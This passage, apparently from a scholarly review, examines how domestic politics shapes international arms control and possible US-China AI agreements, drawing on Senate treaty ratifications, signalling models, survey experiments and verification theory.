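The legislator might approve the dove's treaty anyway. With these numbers, approval is worthwhile if the chance of compliance is above 18 per cent, since compliance brings a gain of 0.09 and cheating a loss of only 0.02. If the loss from cheating were ten times as large, as a hawk might expect if secret cheating on AI could produce a lasting lead, the legislator would need to be 69 per cent confident of compliance.

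In the full model, moderate doves do not have this problem. They want deeper cuts than the legislator will approve but would not sign an unsafe treaty at that depth, so the legislator believes them and only limits how far the cuts go. The most hawkish presidents are perfectly credible but have no use for that credibility, because they reject even the smallest cut that the rival would accept.

Only a more committed dove has to choose between a shallow treaty that will pass and a deeper one that may fail. A hawkish endorser will support the shallow treaty's cuts without getting anything in return. Deeper cuts may fail if the endorser doesn't support them, because a legislator who always approved them anyway would encourage the president to propose them even when they were unsafe.

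### Why an endorsement can be bought and still believed

The dove can avoid this choice by offering the endorser a side payment. The endorser may ask for one because the treaty makes deeper cuts than a hawk would like, or because the endorser belongs to the other party and would like to see the president fail. Kreps and colleagues argue that support won this way is still useful evidence for the legislator, because a well-informed hawk demands a larger side payment to support an unsafe treaty.

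Suppose the endorser is the hawk in the table and values a defeat for the president at 0.12. If the rival will comply, the hawk gains 0.09 from the treaty but gives up 0.12 by helping to pass it, so a payment slightly above 0.03 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the hawk loses 0.068 from the treaty as well as the 0.12, so the payment must be about 0.188. A legislator who sees the hawk accept 0.04 can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe, but could conclude nothing from a payment of 0.2, which the hawk would accept in either case.

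The argument works only if the legislator can see what the president gave up, because that concession is the evidence. A secret promise would hide it. The kind of concession matters too. Kreps and colleagues think that a hawk who took an unrelated favour, such as a project in the home state, would look bought and find it hard to argue that the treaty was safe. A hawk who demands more spending on other weapons can say that the whole package keeps the country strong. This is why side payments for arms control have usually been military.

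Presidents also have a reason to pay the endorser instead of the deciding legislator. A legislator who doesn't know whether the treaty is safe would want a payment so large that no president with an unsafe treaty would make it. The endorser does know and can settle for less.

In this model, a partisan opponent behaves exactly like a sincere but more hawkish one, so observers of the Senate cannot easily tell them apart, and the president has to make concessions to both. When the parties move further apart, the concessions have to be larger, and Democratic presidents have more reason to bypass the Senate by using executive agreements.

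### What presidents paid for six treaties

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. Each pair has one agreement from a Republican presidency and one from a Democratic presidency. The table also includes two multilateral treaties from Bill Clinton's presidency.

| Treaty | President who sought approval | Senate result | Main side payments |
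|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 on each of two agreements | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which Nixon already wanted |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Withdrawn without a vote | Rise of about 4 per cent in defence spending |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Bush, Republican | 95–0 | Almost none |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |
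| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Clinton, Democrat | 74–26 | Conditions on the treaty and a reorganisation of the State Department |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Clinton, Democrat | Rejected, 48–51 | Funding to maintain warheads without testing them |

SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the building of new missile launchers for five years. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a late demand for new weapons, Nixon agreed to invest in the submarine and the bomber. But his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway", and Nixon had requested extra money for the submarine before the agreements were complete. The leading hawk in the Senate, the Democrat Henry Jackson, settled for an amendment that called for equal limits in any later treaty. One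 of Nixon's aides observed that hawks in the president's own party had "nowhere else to go".

Jimmy Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. When he needed Senate votes for SALT II, he sought the endorsement of three senators. He had let General Edward Rowny, a protégé of Senator Henry Jackson, join the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, was planning to run for president and came out against it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence.

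Nunn offered his support in return for a larger defence budget. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for real increases of 4 to 5 per cent a year, when Carter had requested 3. Carter resisted in public, made a partial concession in October and announced an increase of about 4 per cent in December. This risked losing doves' support, since three dovish senators had already warned him not to break the spirit of the treaty by building up other arms. Five days after the December announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain that America's military position was still slipping. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on a vote.

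Kreps and colleagues call this a near success, relying partly on the political scientist Dan Caldwell's conclusion that the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid to late August. But Carter had not yet agreed to Nunn's demands by then, and Nunn was still unsatisfied four months later. SALT II shows clearly that hawks demanded more from a dove than they had from Nixon, but less clearly that meeting their demands would have been enough. Carter also promised the money and never got the treaty, a risk the model leaves out by assuming that the treaty and the side payment take effect together or not at all.

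The second pair is closer in content. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and Barack Obama's New START set the limit at 1,550. Neither treaty required the two countries to destroy the warheads they removed. By some counts Bush's cuts were deeper, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Yet Bush had to do little more than answer questions. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called the treaty flimsy and proposed an amendment to strengthen its checks. The Senate rejected the amendment, then approved the treaty with no votes against.

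Obama mainly tried to win over Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican. Many of Kyl's colleagues had effectively let him negotiate for them, and administration officials contacted him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama promised $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons when he submitted the treaty in May 2010, and added about $4 billion after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections. Kyl still withdrew his support, but Obama kept the offer open and won over another hawkish Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, along with several former Republican secretaries of state. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

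Kyl's change of mind does not fit the model well, because in the model a fair concession always wins the endorser's support. In practice, the endorser can accept a concession and then ask for another or refuse support. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Presidents sometimes invite important senators into the negotiations to settle their demands early, but senators cannot make a binding promise not to ask for more after the rival has signed.

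Other differences between the treaties could also explain why Obama conceded more than Bush. Bush's treaty relied on the inspection system of an earlier agreement. That agreement had expired by 2010, so New START needed a new system, which senators had to examine. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008. Bush faced a Senate in which Democrats, who generally liked arms control, preferred a modest treaty to none. And some of the $85 billion may not have been a concession, since Obama agreed that the arsenal needed modernising, though he said the sum was more than he would have chosen. Two pairs of cases are too few to separate these causes from the effect of the president's reputation.

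### One president, two results

*An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) compares two of Clinton's treaties because a Democratic president faced a Republican Senate both times. The public strongly supported both treaties, but Bower argues that senators risk little by ignoring public opinion on technical questions that few voters follow. In a December 2010 survey, just before the vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty, which supports his argument.

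The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the making and use of chemical weapons, had backing from hawks who needed no concessions. The elder George Bush, a Republican, signed it in January 1993, and Bob Dole, the Republican whom Clinton had beaten in 1996, endorsed it just before the Senate vote in April 1997. Clinton still had to accept 28 conditions and promise the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that the United States would withdraw if other countries used the convention to spread chemical weapons. He also agreed to merge the arms control agency into the State Department, as Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted.

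Many in Washington believed Clinton accepted the merger to get the convention out of Helms' committee. Helms then voted against the convention. The concession did not need to reassure anyone, because Clinton only needed Helms to let a vote take place. The objection that unrelated favours look unseemly is therefore weaker when a single opponent can stop an agreement by doing nothing.

No comparable hawk supported the test ban. Clinton had promised years earlier to fund a programme for keeping warheads reliable without explosions. But Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier treaties, announced that he would vote no, and only 7 per cent of voting Republicans supported the ban. Senate leaders also held the vote in October 1999, about two weeks after they first proposed holding it, which left little time for bargaining.

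Bower puts most weight on whether a president leads a coalition of supporters in the Senate and finds a respected senator to champion the treaty. This fits the idea that an informed hawk's support is decisive, but it suggests that concessions alone may not win that support. The president has to offer them early enough, and to a senator who is willing to make a deal. Bower also quotes a warning from the arms-control specialist Michael Krepon, who thought supporters usually had to ask whether a treaty would be worth what they gave up for it.

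### Whether voters trust hawks more

In the Senate record, the effect of a president's reputation is mixed with the effects of everything else happening at the time. A survey experiment can vary reputation alone. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran such an experiment in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. They asked people to imagine a president in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

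Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12, so the hawk's advantage was 23 points. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had responded. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both kinds of president lost approval, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some.

People gave two reasons for this. They were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, the same mechanism as in the ratification model. They also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The full study, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019), also concludes from a series of experiments that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

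The size of the effect may not carry over to an AI agreement. The imaginary president made a one-sided military withdrawal, whereas an AI agreement would normally place obligations on both countries. Respondents also had a clear description of his character, while real voters have to judge a president from a mixed record or from his party. Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks ran two national survey experiments for *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* They found that Americans do stereotype the parties on foreign policy, but generally less strongly than on domestic policy. A Republican president therefore cannot count on the 23 points just for being a Republican.

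Politicians' incentives also change with their jobs. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) found that party leaders have reasons to do what people expect of their party while in Congress, and to act against those expectations once president. A hawkish senator who argues against talks with China might open them after becoming president.

When Donald Trump prepared to meet Kim Jong Un in 2018, scholars disagreed about whether his threats against North Korea could make a deal easier to sell at home. Mattes and Weeks thought they could, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that he could count on it. If the doubters are right, Trump's talk of winning the AI race may not make an AI agreement much easier to sell either.

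### What could buy support for an AI agreement

The US-China talks have not yet produced an agreement that needed the Senate's approval, so the nuclear cases are the best guide to what a leader might have to concede to hawks to win their support for one. An incident channel should take few concessions, because it cuts nothing that hawks value and requires little trust. A cap on AI training would take much larger ones.

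Leaders have traditionally won hawks over with defence spending, and for AI this may be one of the safer concessions. A hawk who accepted a cap on training in return for more submarines or missile defences would get a stronger military without any increase in the danger that the cap was meant to reduce. But spending on military AI could bring back some of that danger, for example if an agreement limited the most capable models and the president won votes for it by funding a programme to build powerful AI agents for cyberattacks.

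The same difficulty is worse with compute, because a data centre that the government builds for permitted military work could also train a forbidden model, whereas a submarine cannot become an anti-missile system. Large new data centres would let the United States break the cap more quickly, give China more reason to expect that it might, and make compliance harder to check.

Hawks in Washington might want tighter controls on AI chip exports, and a president could offer these in exchange for their support for a cap on training. The controls would also give hawks some protection against Chinese cheating, because a China with fewer advanced chips would have more trouble gaining a lead that way. But China wants looser controls, so a president who tightened them to win a senator's vote would make the deal worse for China, and it could fail in Beijing instead of in the Senate. If the agreement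 promised China more chips in return for restraint, this concession to hawks would cancel the bargain.

The easiest concessions to hawks are those the president would like to make anyway, as Nixon found with his submarine. A dovish president might fund better protection of American models against theft and better intelligence on Chinese AI projects. Many hawks already worry about theft, and better intelligence would make a breach of an agreement easier to detect. Neither measure increases the risk of losing control of an AI system. However, hawks may want much more than this in exchange for a cap on training, and China could object to the intelligence work.

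It is less clear who could act as the informed endorser for an AI agreement. Nunn and Kyl had studied nuclear weapons for years and could judge a treaty largely from what the government knew. Much of the important knowledge about AI belongs to the companies that build the models, and those companies have large commercial interests in the result. A leading developer might welcome a cap that froze its lead, so its support would be weak evidence that China would comply. AI also resembles trade more than missiles in that it affects many businesses. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument fits issues like trade poorly, because lobbying increases the number of groups that want something in return for their support and reduces the president's information advantage.

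### How much compensation a rival will accept

The model assumes that the rival accepts any treaty with large enough cuts and does not respond to what the president later promises hawks at home. This simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves out the most important danger of promising hawks new weapons, which is that the rival may respond to them.

In the earlier illustration, the endorser wanted a payment worth slightly more than 0.03. Spending outside the treaty that raised the home country's military effort from 0.16 to 0.19 would be worth about 0.032 to the hawk, which is just enough. If the rival judges outcomes by the same formula with g = 1, it still gains from the treaty at that level. But if the home country's total effort rose above about 0.23, giving hawks back roughly four-fifths of the 0.09 cut, the rival would be better off with no treaty.

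This danger did not materialise in the nuclear cases, where neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered. One reason may be that both sides expected arms control to move spending elsewhere but still valued it as a guide to what the other would build. Rivals may worry more about AI, because a few months' lead could matter more and it would be harder to tell which new projects threatened the agreement.

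A rival's reaction could also help the president. As Schelling pointed out, a negotiator with stubborn opponents at home can sometimes get better terms abroad. A dovish president might then satisfy the endorser with an extra Chinese concession instead of an extra submarine. Kreps and colleagues accept this possibility but expect bargaining at home to continue after the signing.

### Why a leader in Beijing may face a different price

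All of these votes and surveys are American. Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders, so they use a leader's reputation to judge whether an agreement is wise. Leaders who face no competitive election do not need to persuade voters. The senior officials who can restrain such leaders usually know foreign affairs well and would learn little from seeing a hawk change course. Goldfien therefore expects hawks to be better at making peace in democracies and doves to be better in autocracies, where doves can act on their preferences.

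Goldfien examines two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin, both elected hawks, reached agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat, both unelected doves. The two rivalries differed in many other ways, including geography and the balance of power, which makes those factors less likely to explain both agreements. But because both cases ended in agreement, they cannot show how often an elected hawk and an unelected dove fail to reach one.

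On this argument, a Chinese leader who wanted an AI agreement would not have to offer a hawk concessions in return for reassuring an uncertain legislature. He might still have to compensate the army or a ministry that stood to lose money or authority, even if it understood the agreement well. Nixon's concessions to the Joint Chiefs were partly of this kind. Goldfien's theory concerns credibility and does not cover how large such concessions would be. American negotiators could not easily tell whether Xi had made any, because so little is known about divisions in Beijing.

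## How rivals judge each other's intentions when each side is divided

A government that cannot see how its rival makes decisions has to judge the rival mostly by its actions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can take steps to reassure each other, whereas many scholars have argued that mistrust prevents cooperation. These steps are costly signals, acts that a leader who plans to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

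### How an act of restraint builds trust

Suppose a government could halt a weapons programme in the hope that its rival will do the same. In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and not Kydd's, the government puts the chance of that at 60 per cent and loses 5 if the rival takes advantage. A cooperative government values mutual restraint at 10, so it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 and halts the programme. A hostile government values mutual restraint at only 3, so it expects −0.2 and carries on. The rival can therefore tell which kind of government it faces, but only if the possible loss is between 4.5 and 15. Both kinds would halt if the loss were smaller, and neither would if it were larger.

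Real governments are less predictable, so a costly step usually changes a rival's estimate of their intentions without making it certain. In another invented example, an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cooperative. It expects cooperative governments to take a certain costly step 80 per cent of the time, and hostile ones 20 per cent. Out of 100 such rivals, 8 of the 10 cooperative ones would take the step, and so would 18 of the 90 hostile ones. So 8 of the 26 governments that took the step would be cooperative, and seeing the step raises the observer's estimate from 10 to 31 per cent. A second step with the same probabilities raises it to 64 per cent. If hostile governments took the step as often as cooperative ones, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent however many steps the rival took.

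The second step is new evidence only if a hostile government that took the first might refuse the second. A government with a settled plan to deceive would take both. If all 18 hostile governments had such a plan, and the 8 cooperative ones also repeated the step, the estimated chance that the government is cooperative would stay at 31 per cent. A rival therefore learns less from a repeat of the first step than from a new one that would hurt a deceiver more.

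Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments for *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence against the view, common among "offensive realists", that states must always assume the worst about one another. But players in a laboratory decide for themselves, whereas a leader who wants to make a reassuring gesture may first have to overcome opposition from a faction at home.

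### What an observer learns when nothing happens

In the example, only 2 of the 74 governments that don't take the step would be cooperative, so when a government doesn't take it, the estimated chance that it is cooperative falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Now suppose that each rival has a hawkish faction that can block such steps, for instance by refusing to fund them, and that it blocks sincere and insincere attempts equally often.

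| How often the faction blocks an attempt | Estimate after a step | Estimate after no step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 31% | 3% |
| Half the time | 31% | 7% |
| Nine times in ten | 31% | 9% |

A cooperative step that gets through is as informative as it would be without the faction, because the faction blocks the same share of steps by cooperative and uncooperative leaders. The absence of a step is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. If the faction is very strong, an observer who sees no step should hardly change its mind, since a cooperative leader would probably have failed to get one through too.

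The faction may also know better than the foreign observer which gestures are sincere. If hawks recognise false gestures and let them pass, but block half of the sincere ones, a completed step raises the observer's estimate that the leader is cooperative only to 18 per cent. But a gesture may be stronger evidence if the leader had to fight for it at home. If cooperative leaders would accept such a fight 40 per cent of the time and hostile ones only 5 per cent, the estimate after a step rises to 47 per cent. Many leaders will not accept that fight. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders think they will lose more at home by compromising than they will gain abroad.

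To use this reasoning, an observer has to know which steps a faction could have blocked. Beijing can often find this out because Congress votes in public and Chinese analysts can read the laws that restrict NASA's dealings with China. They can also see that the president may loosen many chip controls without asking Congress, so they can infer more about his own preferences when he doesn't. Washington knows much less about who can block what in Beijing. If China doesn't answer a proposal to share information about AI accidents, American officials cannot easily tell whether Xi rejected it, a security ministry obstructed it, or nobody with authority considered it. Hawks will assume Xi rejected it and doves may prefer to think a ministry obstructed it, but China's silence gives them little evidence to settle the disagreement.

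### Why upheaval in a rival can lead to an agreement

States can use costly signals to build trust deliberately. Vaynman (2026) argues that enemies can also reach agreements without much trust, when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure what to expect from it. This upheaval could be a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest. A new leader may bring different ideas about security, and unrest may force a government to choose between weapons and social spending. The other country only needs a reason to doubt its old opinion, even if it does not know whether the change is for the better.

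Under Vaynman's definition, an observer is most uncertain when it sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival has strong reasons to break a deal. At 10 or 90 per cent, it holds a firm belief. Uncertainty therefore increases when the estimate moves from either end towards the middle without changing the observer's best guess about the rival. In the earlier example, the rise from 10 to 31 per cent in the estimated chance that the rival is cooperative fits this description. The move to 64 per cent goes further, since the observer now thinks the rival is more likely to be cooperative than hostile.

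When states become less certain of a rival's intentions, their response depends on what they believed before. States that trusted each other may have practised restraint without written rules. Once they become less sure, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light checks, such as reports on their own activities. States that expected to be cheated had no agreement. They may risk one once they see some chance that the rival has changed, but only with monitoring intrusive enough to detect cheating.

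A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the two paths lead to different kinds of agreement. A state gains 10 if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 15 under an informal understanding, 6 if reporting gives some warning, and 1 if inspectors discover the cheating early. Reporting reduces the state's payoff by 1 whether or not the rival cheats, and intrusive monitoring reduces it by 3, partly because foreign inspectors may learn things the state would rather hide. Having no agreement is worth 0.

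| Chance that the rival is cooperative | Informal understanding | Light reporting | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12.5 | −5.4 | −2.9 | No agreement |
| 40% | −5.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 70% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | Light reporting |
| 95% | 8.8 | 8.2 | 6.5 | Informal understanding |

Upheaval moves a trusted rival from the bottom row to the one above it, and a distrusted rival from the top row to the one below it. Both moves produce a formal agreement where there was none. The second agreement is fragile, because if intrusive monitoring lowered the payoff by 5 instead of 3, its net value at 40 per cent would be −1.6 and the rivals would sign nothing. An AI agreement between distrustful rivals would face this problem if the only reliable checks exposed the models or data centres that each side most wanted to protect.

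### What the record of agreements supports

Vaynman's catalogue of about 225 agreements since 1713 includes demilitarised zones, bans on chemical weapons and terms that victors imposed on the defeated. Vaynman tests whether upheaval makes a pair of states more likely to sign an agreement, using logistic regressions, which estimate how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Multinomial logit models, which handle more than two outcomes, help to test whether upheaval affects the amount of monitoring. The measures of upheaval include changes of leader and cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes.

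Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which preceded the book, covers agreements from 1816 to 2007. In it, Vaynman found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences on arms control. Their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts.

These findings fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. A failing economy could bring down a government and also make its successor want to spend less on defence. The agreement would then owe more to the economy than to the rival's uncertainty. The catalogue also contains fewer than one agreement a year worldwide, so even if political upheaval made an agreement much more likely, most upheavals would not be followed by one.

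The book's case studies can also be read in more than one way. Egypt had food riots in 1977, Israel elected Menachem Begin the same year, and the two countries made peace in 1979. Vaynman sees the peace as an effect of upheaval on both sides, while Goldfien explains it by the combination of an elected hawk and an unelected dove, and both could be right. Iran's case shows that upheaval can also hinder agreement. In 2009, after a disputed election and mass protests, Iran tentatively agreed to exchange nuclear fuel with foreign powers, but rivals of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad attacked the deal and it collapsed. The major nuclear agreement came in 2015, two years after Iranians elected a new president.

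### The missile treaty of 1987

Vaynman's main case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan's senior advisers brought him a list of unresolved points in the draft treaty because negotiations had stalled. The top item was how much verification to demand. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to limit their weapons.

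Soviet officials also had doubts about American intentions. Reagan had called their country an "evil empire" and wanted to build missile defences. But a December 1986 memo in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet arms-control official, described Reagan as in difficulty at home after the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether these pressures would make the United States more serious about restraint. The evidence is thinner than on the American side because few precise accounts of the Soviet discussions exist.

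The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987 included intrusive monitoring. Vaynman argues that the two governments' uncertainty about each other's intentions probably helped. American officials who were sure of Soviet bad faith would have seen no point in a treaty, and officials who fully trusted Gorbachev would have had less reason to insist on inspections.

Kydd also applies his theory to Gorbachev, but gives more weight to deliberate reassurance. If he is right, Soviet concessions should have improved American views of Soviet intentions before the agreement. The September meeting is some evidence for Vaynman's account, because the president's advisers were still arguing about those intentions three months before the signing. But the two accounts overlap, because a Soviet government that planned to cheat would have been less likely to accept foreign inspectors,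 so accepting them was itself a costly signal.

One objection is that the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and no missile treaty followed. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's arrival as different because Gorbachev also replaced many of the people around him and brought in new ideas. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to use for forecasting. An observer would have to decide at the time whether a new leader would bring real upheaval or more of the same, and in 1985 American officials could not be sure.

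### When uncertainty increases the danger

Political scientists usually associate uncertainty with conflict, because states that don't know each other's intentions prepare for the worst, negotiations fail and crises escalate. On this view, governments create international institutions to reduce the uncertainty. Vaynman agrees that institutions provide information, but argues that states would have less use for them if they were already sure of each other's intentions.

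Wu, Licht and Wolford argue in *Same as the Old Boss?* that new leaders have a reason to bluff about how willing they are to fight, because they want a reputation for toughness, and that their rivals have a reason to test them. Both may take steps that make war more likely. Among democracies, the paper predicts that the danger will be greatest when a new leader does not depend on the predecessor's supporters. Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I* explains that a rival can assume a new leader from the same party will behave much like the old one, but a leader from the opposing party is harder to predict. That leader may also be in office for years, so the benefits of an early show of strength could last longer.

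This is consistent with Vaynman's theory, because Wu and colleagues study doubt about whether a leader will fight, while Vaynman studies doubt about whether a state will keep an agreement. The same change of government can raise both doubts, and two countries can sign an agreement and go through a crisis within months of each other, as India and Pakistan did in 1999. In February, after both countries had changed leaders, they signed the Lahore Declaration, which Vaynman treats as a hedge, and agreed to warn each other of missile tests. By the summer they were fighting near Kargil in Kashmir.

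For the United States and China, the theory suggests that American elections will produce more openings than Chinese politics, at least while Xi remains in power. A new president gives Beijing a reason to reconsider its view of Washington. But as Miller found for the Cold War, a new administration loses about a year to reviewing its predecessor's policy. American officials may therefore be least able to negotiate when Chinese officials are most willing to reconsider, and the new president may also want to look tough.

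### How a state could show that it will not use AI to dominate

AI makes reassurance harder if it could give one country overwhelming power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other countries feared that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, but fear of it could still tempt a rival to attack first. Their strategy of restraint would let the United States develop powerful AI while convincing rivals that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival.

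Two problems weaken ordinary signals of intent. A promise that suits a country today may not bind it once it is far more powerful, and a country's intentions can change when its leaders do or when dominance comes within reach. Divided politics makes the second problem worse. Even if a dovish president is sincere, a rival has to consider the hawk who could win the next election and inherit the same AI systems.

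| Type of signal | Example | How far Patell and Guest find it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | A vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Some value, but probably too weak alone |
| Cost that the country cannot recover | Money spent to show good faith | Poor, because an aggressive state would pay too |
| Deposit that the country can lose | AI chips placed under another country's control | More promising if the deposit is large enough |
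| Removal of the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only after an attack | Complete reassurance if it worked, but the technology is speculative |

Unrecoverable costs receive a low rating, seemingly against the usual logic of costly signals, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one does. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that fails to reassure its rival faces a preventive war that costs it c, and an aggressive state that avoids the war later gains V from domination. If c = 30 and V = 100, for example, a restrained state would accept a cost of up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would accept up to 130 because it would also gain V. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too. Kydd's condition fails here because the untrustworthy state would accept the higher cost.

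A penalty for breaking the promise can make a state keep it without revealing whether that state is aggressive. If an aggressive state would gain 100 from domination but lose reputation worth 20, it would still go ahead. If it would also forfeit a deposit worth 80 or more, it would have nothing to gain. Both kinds of state would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind it faced.

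Chips could make a useful deposit because the United States could keep using them remotely while another country hosted them and could seize or destroy them. But a deposit that seems enormous now might look small to a country that AI had made much richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the host country could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began. They accept that such measures go far beyond what Washington would agree to today.

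Patell and Guest's nearer-term proposals are more modest. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with records of restraint, and the government could publish rules for its own use of AI. Congress could require more oversight of secret weapons programmes and consultation before a first strike. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, though several together might be. Some could backfire; for instance, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close.

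As the proposals for Congress show, a legislature that can obstruct an agreement can also obstruct an attack, which gives a rival some reason to believe a promise of restraint. The law would need careful wording to cover AI-enabled strikes, which could involve no troops and be over within hours. One unsuccessful bill, from 2014, required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Hawks might also oppose the law because it would limit the freedom to strike quickly, the same limit that would reassure Beijing.

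Reassuring a rival is much easier if it is unsure how great the danger is. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50 per cent chance that AI could bring decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against them. The combined chance is 10 per cent. If they would consider a preventive attack only above 8 per cent, the United States could bring the total below that threshold by reducing the last estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, without having to prove its good intentions. This is why Patell and Guest think weak signals, including regular diplomatic contact, may still be useful, although giving a private assurance requires no sacrifice.

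### Whether a rival can tell performance from policy

A leader who gives a hawkish speech may intend to act on it, or may be speaking to people at home. How much a rival can learn from the speech depends on how often a cooperative leader would give the same one. Suppose cooperative American presidents promised to beat China in AI 80 per cent of the time, and hostile ones 95 per cent. If Chinese officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a president was cooperative, hearing the promise should lower their estimate only to about 9 per cent. By this reasoning, Beijing should have learned very little from Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", because American politicians of many kinds say similar things.

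A conciliatory speech to the same voters would be more surprising. If cooperative presidents gave one 20 per cent of the time and hostile ones 5 per cent, it would raise the estimate to 31 per cent, as much as the costly step did. But a deceptive president could easily give the same speech, and would have a reason to once Beijing began to rely on such speeches, unless the anger of hawks at home made them politically damaging.

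Foreign observers may also mistake a company's statements for its government's policy. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. These military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, an American company that lobbies against a safety law by talking about defeating China could make Washington look more hostile than it is.

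A rival would be mistaken to dismiss all hawkish talk, because even a speech meant only to please voters can limit what a president is able to sign. If a president promises victory in the AI race, opponents can quote that promise against any later compromise. Harsh language need not rule out an agreement. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it four years later. But Soviet leaders could not have known in 1983 that he would do so, and what his government built and what it offered in negotiations gave them better evidence than his speeches.

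Budgets, deployments and export rules are better evidence about AI policy than speeches are, although the most important AI work may be secret. A president may also privately blame a hostile speech on the need to satisfy hawks. This excuse is easy to make, but it is more believable if it includes a prediction that the rival can check. Suppose a president tells Beijing that he will denounce China on Monday and send experts to discuss AI accidents on Thursday. On Monday, Beijing would still have little reason to trust him. If the experts arrived, it would have some grounds for thinking that his next denunciation was meant to satisfy hawks.

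## How compliance could be checked, and why checking creates its own opponents

Verification, the collection and judgment of evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, can reduce a government's need to guess at its rival's intentions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that any state could prove it has no forbidden weapons by letting its rival look everywhere, but that inspectors would then also see things the agreement doesn't cover, such as gaps in a base's defences. Rivals don't use verification more, on this account, because the inspecting state could use that knowledge in an arms race or a war.

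### The trade-off between transparency and security

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Checks must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay. They must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what its inspectors have learned. In Coe and Vaynman's model, checks are good enough to deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

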